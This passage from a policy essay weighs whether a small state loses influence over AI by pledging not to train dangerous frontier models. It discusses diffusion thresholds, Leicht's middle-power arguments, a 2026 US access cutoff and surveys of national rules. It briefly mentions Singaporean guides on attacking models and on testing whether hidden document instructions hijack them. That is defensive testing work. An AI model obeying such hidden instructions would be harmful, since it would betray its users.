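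In this model, campaigners could restart the spread and bring in everyone by persuading E to accept three members instead of four. Persuading G to join for its own reasons would also work, because G would become the fourth member, although G is more reluctant than D or E. More effort in Alvia would achieve nothing. But nobody can know a government's threshold in advance, and ministers may not know it themselves.

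A cascade also needs an actor with a threshold of zero, meaning one that will move before anyone else has. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons may lack one, because many willing governments may all be waiting for another to host the talks.

The model is too pessimistic about withdrawals. Suppose all ten have joined and D then leaves because it feels threatened. J, which needs nine others, now sees only eight and leaves too. That leaves I with seven of the eight it needs, and the departures continue until only Alvia, B and C remain. The five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty did not set off a chain like this. Members had changed their laws, destroyed their stocks and got used to the rule, so a drop in membership was not enough to make them leave. The model also leaves out governments that join early to get credit for leading, as Petrova found, and lose interest once many others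 have joined.

### Counting compute instead of states

Even if all ten small states join, the norm covers only 6 percent of the world's frontier compute. If the spread stops at three, it covers 0.6 percent. Suppose that two large states, X and Y, hold 75 and 15 percent, close to the American and Chinese shares in 2025, and other countries hold the remaining 4 percent. If Y joined, it would add two and a half times as much compute as all ten small states together.

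The small states' share could still decide the outcome in one situation. Suppose X would accept limits once countries with 20 percent of the world's compute had done so. The ten states have 6 percent and Y has 15, so neither is enough alone, but X would join if both accepted limits, because together they have 21 percent. If Y is waiting for X, though, the ten states can only wait as well.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a state could contribute. If J were the only producer of the machines that make advanced chips, its 2 percent share would greatly understate its importance, because J could affect how many chips X and Y had in ten years. Persuading J would then be worth more than persuading the other nine. But J has the highest threshold in the table, and a real country with that much to sell would probably be just as hard to persuade.

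## Whether self-restraint costs a small state its influence over AI

A pledge like Alvia's law may reduce one kind of influence over AI and increase another. Influence can mean access (the ability to obtain frontier models, chips and investment), voice (a seat where others write rules or assess risks) or convening power (the ability to bring governments together around a proposal). New Zealand lost American exercises and intelligence over its ship ban but later spoke for 125 states at the United Nations. Norway suspended its cluster shells partly to be more credible as the host of treaty talks.

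### The case against regulating from outside

The fullest argument that restraint reduces influence comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In the January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht criticises AI safety campaigners who try to influence American developers through middle powers. These campaigners have promoted safety laws in the EU and Britain, lobbied governments to press Washington, and looked for signatories to a treaty. Leicht thinks this approach was always weak and no longer works.

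Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. He thinks the safety chapter in its code of practice for general-purpose models is effective, but doubts that the EU would enforce anything burdensome, because a developer could ask the US government to intervene. Even the EU's transparency requirements may add little to California's SB 53, which already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Leicht also thinks this kind of regulation works best when few people are paying attention. Officials built up the EU's data protection law quietly, and companies had adapted to it before opposition grew. AI is now a matter of national strategy, and the US government watches who regulates its companies.

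According to Leicht, the attempts also do harm. Countries have limited leverage over the United States, and a government that uses it on frontier safety has less left for its own economy and security. Campaigners who ask for that sacrifice lose credibility at home, and American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European. He offers less evidence for this than for the weakness of the EU's law. He names no country that has lost access to models because it regulated them, and his account of the reputational damage rests mostly on his own reading of the politics.

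Researchers also disagree about how weak the EU's rules are, and Schwab and colleagues set out two views. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra paperwork only for Europe, so EU rules need not change what it builds. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program, argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code end up following it worldwide because making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The EU has only just begun to apply these rules, so neither view has been tested much.

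Leicht's argument is stronger against a small state like Alvia than against the EU if the state tries to change what companies do elsewhere, because it has far less market power. The argument is weaker against a law about Alvia's own territory. Leicht objects to market rules because in effect they regulate development abroad, but a ban on training in Alvia would not restrict training in Texas. The US government would therefore have less reason to retaliate, though this is a guess.

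### The permanent periphery

Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in July, makes a broader economic argument. It assumes that AI will transform the economy and that American developers will take most of the gains. The American government could tax those companies and share the money, or slow automation. Other governments could do neither, yet their workers would face cheaper foreign competition and their citizens would face criminals equipped with AI. A country on the periphery would keep growing and would not be poor by today's standards, but others would grow much faster, until it had little to sell them and no say in what they did.

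Leicht blames this on protectionism, not safety rules. He fears that governments will favour weak domestic AI, then shield a growing number of industries that cannot compete without better models, and perhaps withdraw from frontier AI altogether, giving up access and adoption as well as development. Under its law, Alvia would give up only development, and its companies and hospitals could still buy the best models on sale. Leicht reports that rules in large parts of Europe and East Asia already make public bodies favour domestic models. Schwab and colleagues found no such rule in their sample, but they mapped only risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, so they may have missed industrial policy.

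Part of Leicht's remedy does conflict with a pledge. He advises governments to offer American developers sites, money, electricity or political tolerance for data centres in return for exclusive access to the AI those centres support. A country that refuses to host dangerous training has a less attractive site to offer. It could still host chips used to answer users' questions, which is what it needs for its own access, but a developer might offer less for a data centre that it could not also use for training.

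The argument also depends on frontier models staying well ahead. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes an alternative in which open-source models remain good enough for most purposes and many countries have less at stake in the frontier. Leicht doubts this will last. He expects the rising cost of computing to leave followers behind, and notes that in cyber defence or financial trading no model is good enough if the opponent has a better one.

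### When Washington cut off access

In 2026 the United States showed how quickly it can remove access to AI models. In April Anthropic released its Mythos model to a short list of users, all in the United States. Leicht reports that the government intervened when the company wanted to extend the list. In early June President Trump signed an order asking developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026).

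On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most capable models. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, quotes the order as covering foreigners "whether inside or outside" the country. According to the American law and national security website Lawfare, officials cited a possible way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI, but never to a model.

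American institutions got access back first. More than 100 had Mythos again while Fable was still unavailable, according to *The Once And Future Fable #5* in thezvi's AI newsletter. Both models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

Since then the government has settled into what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "'voluntary' in name only" and reports that officials finalised it in early August without publishing it. Conner notes that nobody outside knows for certain which models it covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Because a small state does not know the terms of access, it cannot work out how a pledge would affect its own.

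The June order is good evidence that access is fragile, but it does not show that restraint endangers access, because it applied to every foreign country, including those with no binding rules on AI. The order also casts some doubt on Leicht's remedy. He thinks Washington would find it hard to go back on a deal once a foreign partner had paid for the data centres, since it would lose usable computing power. In June, however, the government acted in a single evening, and American customers lost service too. Nobody knows whether a deal like the one he proposes would have stopped the order.

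Alternatives appeared within days. On 13 June Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any company run it on its own hardware. The next day Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Such models limit how much Washington can take away, but a country that relied on them would need Chinese developers to keep publishing them, and Leicht sees signs that they are stopping.

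New Zealand is a closer precedent for punishment, because the United States singled it out. Most countries now depend on American companies for frontier AI, so a small state has reason to fear similar treatment. But no comparable punishment appears to have followed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, whose signatories did little that the United States would want to punish.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

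Middle powers have mostly avoided the risk of losing influence through self-restraint by writing non-binding rules. Schwab and colleagues found 85 binding provisions across twenty jurisdictions. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of them, and ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

Binding rules on the companies that build the models are rarer still. Only the EU and South Korea impose duties based on a property of the model itself. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, with two added conditions on how advanced the model is and how severe the risk is. Of 136 provisions on testing and verification, six are binding. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of these require a developer to test its model, since their abstract mentions only the EU but their detailed findings also include Korea.

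Bans on dangerous AI abilities are very rare. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking. None of the 127 specifies the level of ability that triggers it, and more than half do not assign anyone to detect breaches. Alvia's law would therefore have almost no competition as a model for other countries.

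Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments have already made the change Leicht recommends, because most of their rules concern how people use AI. If so, few governments outside the EU were following the strategy he attacks. But the survey does not show that he is right about the strategy's drawbacks, because it does not measure what any country gained or lost by adopting its rules. It covers the texts of rules up to 30 July 2026 and excludes defence.

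The motives are not clear from the texts either. Jurisdictions with more developed AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules, while Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted demanding bills that their parliaments have not passed. A Canadian expert told the researchers that Canada avoided a general AI law because it prioritised commercialising the technology, a motive unrelated to fear of American retaliation. Written law can also understate the pressure on companies. According to a Japanese expert, companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

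### Building capacity instead

The rival strategy is for a small state to become too useful for the great powers and their companies to ignore. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests. Among other things, it suggests that governments concentrate investment in one or two niches and exchange what they produce for guaranteed access to advanced models or computing power. It considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent path for many middle powers. An aligned state would find it hard to make a pledge that its patron disliked. A state that specialised in safety testing would have less difficulty, since it can test models without building them.

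Singapore has put much of its effort into testing. Schwab and colleagues list several Singaporean guides that explain how to attack a model to find its weaknesses and how to check whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack it. AI Verify, the government's testing framework, is one of very few official toolkits that name specific attacks. Singapore doesn't require anyone to use the guides or the framework. Its only firm commitment is a promise in its 2023 strategy that the government will test frontier models, and it needs developers' cooperation to do so. Independent evaluators elsewhere report that developers give them inconsistent access to models, for days rather than weeks.

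In return, Singapore has gained a voice. It was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. There is no sign that its expertise gave it special access to models, since the June order covered Singaporeans like everyone else.

The United Arab Emirates has sought influence over AI by hosting data centres. Chatham House's paper on sovereign AI shows a model of the Stargate data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, part of an American-led programme. The Emirates have also set more limits on what AI may be able to do than any other jurisdiction in the survey. Ten of their 19 prohibitions concern abilities, and their ethics guidelines say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. These limits have not deterred the data centre's backers. But the country's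 only binding provisions are two data protection rules in a Dubai financial zone, so the case shows only that a state can adopt non-binding limits without losing such investment. It is unknown whether the investors would have stayed if the limits had been law.

Seats on international bodies are poor evidence for either strategy. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to its scientific panel on AI. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists experts from Singapore, the Emirates, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with fewer than 60,000 people, but none from Norway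 or Kenya. Geographical balance evidently mattered more than a country's testing expertise or leadership on safety.

Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes, although it has no binding AI rules and has not yet set up the incident reporting channel promised in its strategy. Schwab and colleagues warn that the better-resourced partner in such partnerships tends to set the agenda and the methods. Even a well-equipped institute may have little power. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

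Many small states have little influence to lose. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance. Eleven countries outside the Council of Europe, none of them African, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI.

### What a small state would give up

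The main reply to Leicht is that a state with no frontier developer gives up very little by promising not to develop dangerous AI, because it could not have built a frontier model anyway. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites estimates that private investment in American AI approached $286 billion in 2025, and that five American companies would spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to those sums.

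A joint project to build frontier models is the one case where self-restraint could make a small state lose influence. Leicht thinks middle powers should band together to build their own (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of an interview with him), and President Macron proposed something similar in September. Alvia could not take part, because its law forbids the use of Alvian money and equipment for training above its limit. It would lose influence if such a project succeeded, but on Brookings' figures the two great powers would probably outspend the project.

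*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that middle powers should press their demands on Washington now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. If that is right, a small state should be reluctant to restrain itself without getting something in return. It might welcome data centres that run models for users, refuse those that train dangerous models, and ask developers in return to let its testers examine new models before release. No state appears to have tried this bargain.

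Supporters of a pledge also expect early movers to gain standing, as Norway did on cluster munitions. This is still conjecture for AI. Norway and Finland won the support of 20 other leaders for their Call without giving up anything, so a state can apparently convene others on frontier AI without restraining itself first. A pledge that requires sacrifice might persuade other governments to accept obligations, which the Call did not attempt, but that is also untested.

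How much influence a small state would lose depends on what its pledge covers. The estimates below are judgements, because only one of these measures, Japan's purchasing rules, has a clear precedent in the survey.

| Measure | Access | Voice | Convening power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous training at home | Little loss, unless a joint project succeeds | Little change | Possible gain |
| Refusal to host others' dangerous training | Weaker position in bargaining for models | Little change | Larger possible gain, because it costs something |
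| Exclusion of foreign developers that break the rule | Direct loss of their products | Gain only if larger markets do the same | Possible gain, with a higher risk of American retaliation |
| Testing requirements for government purchases | Small loss if some suppliers withdraw | Gain in knowledge | Little change |

Japan's 2026 guideline requires companies that supply the government with generative AI to pass checks before release and again after a major update. They must provide evidence about the model, and the guideline does not favour Japanese suppliers, so it avoids the protectionism that Leicht warns about. A small state could require the same, although developers could more easily turn down its business.

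A badly drafted pledge could damage the expertise that gives a small state influence. Testers have to try to make a model help with a biological weapon or automate AI research to find out whether it can. A law that punished anyone who did this would drive testers abroad. Alvia would need to exempt licensed testers and let them withhold dangerous results from the public while sharing them with institutes in other countries.
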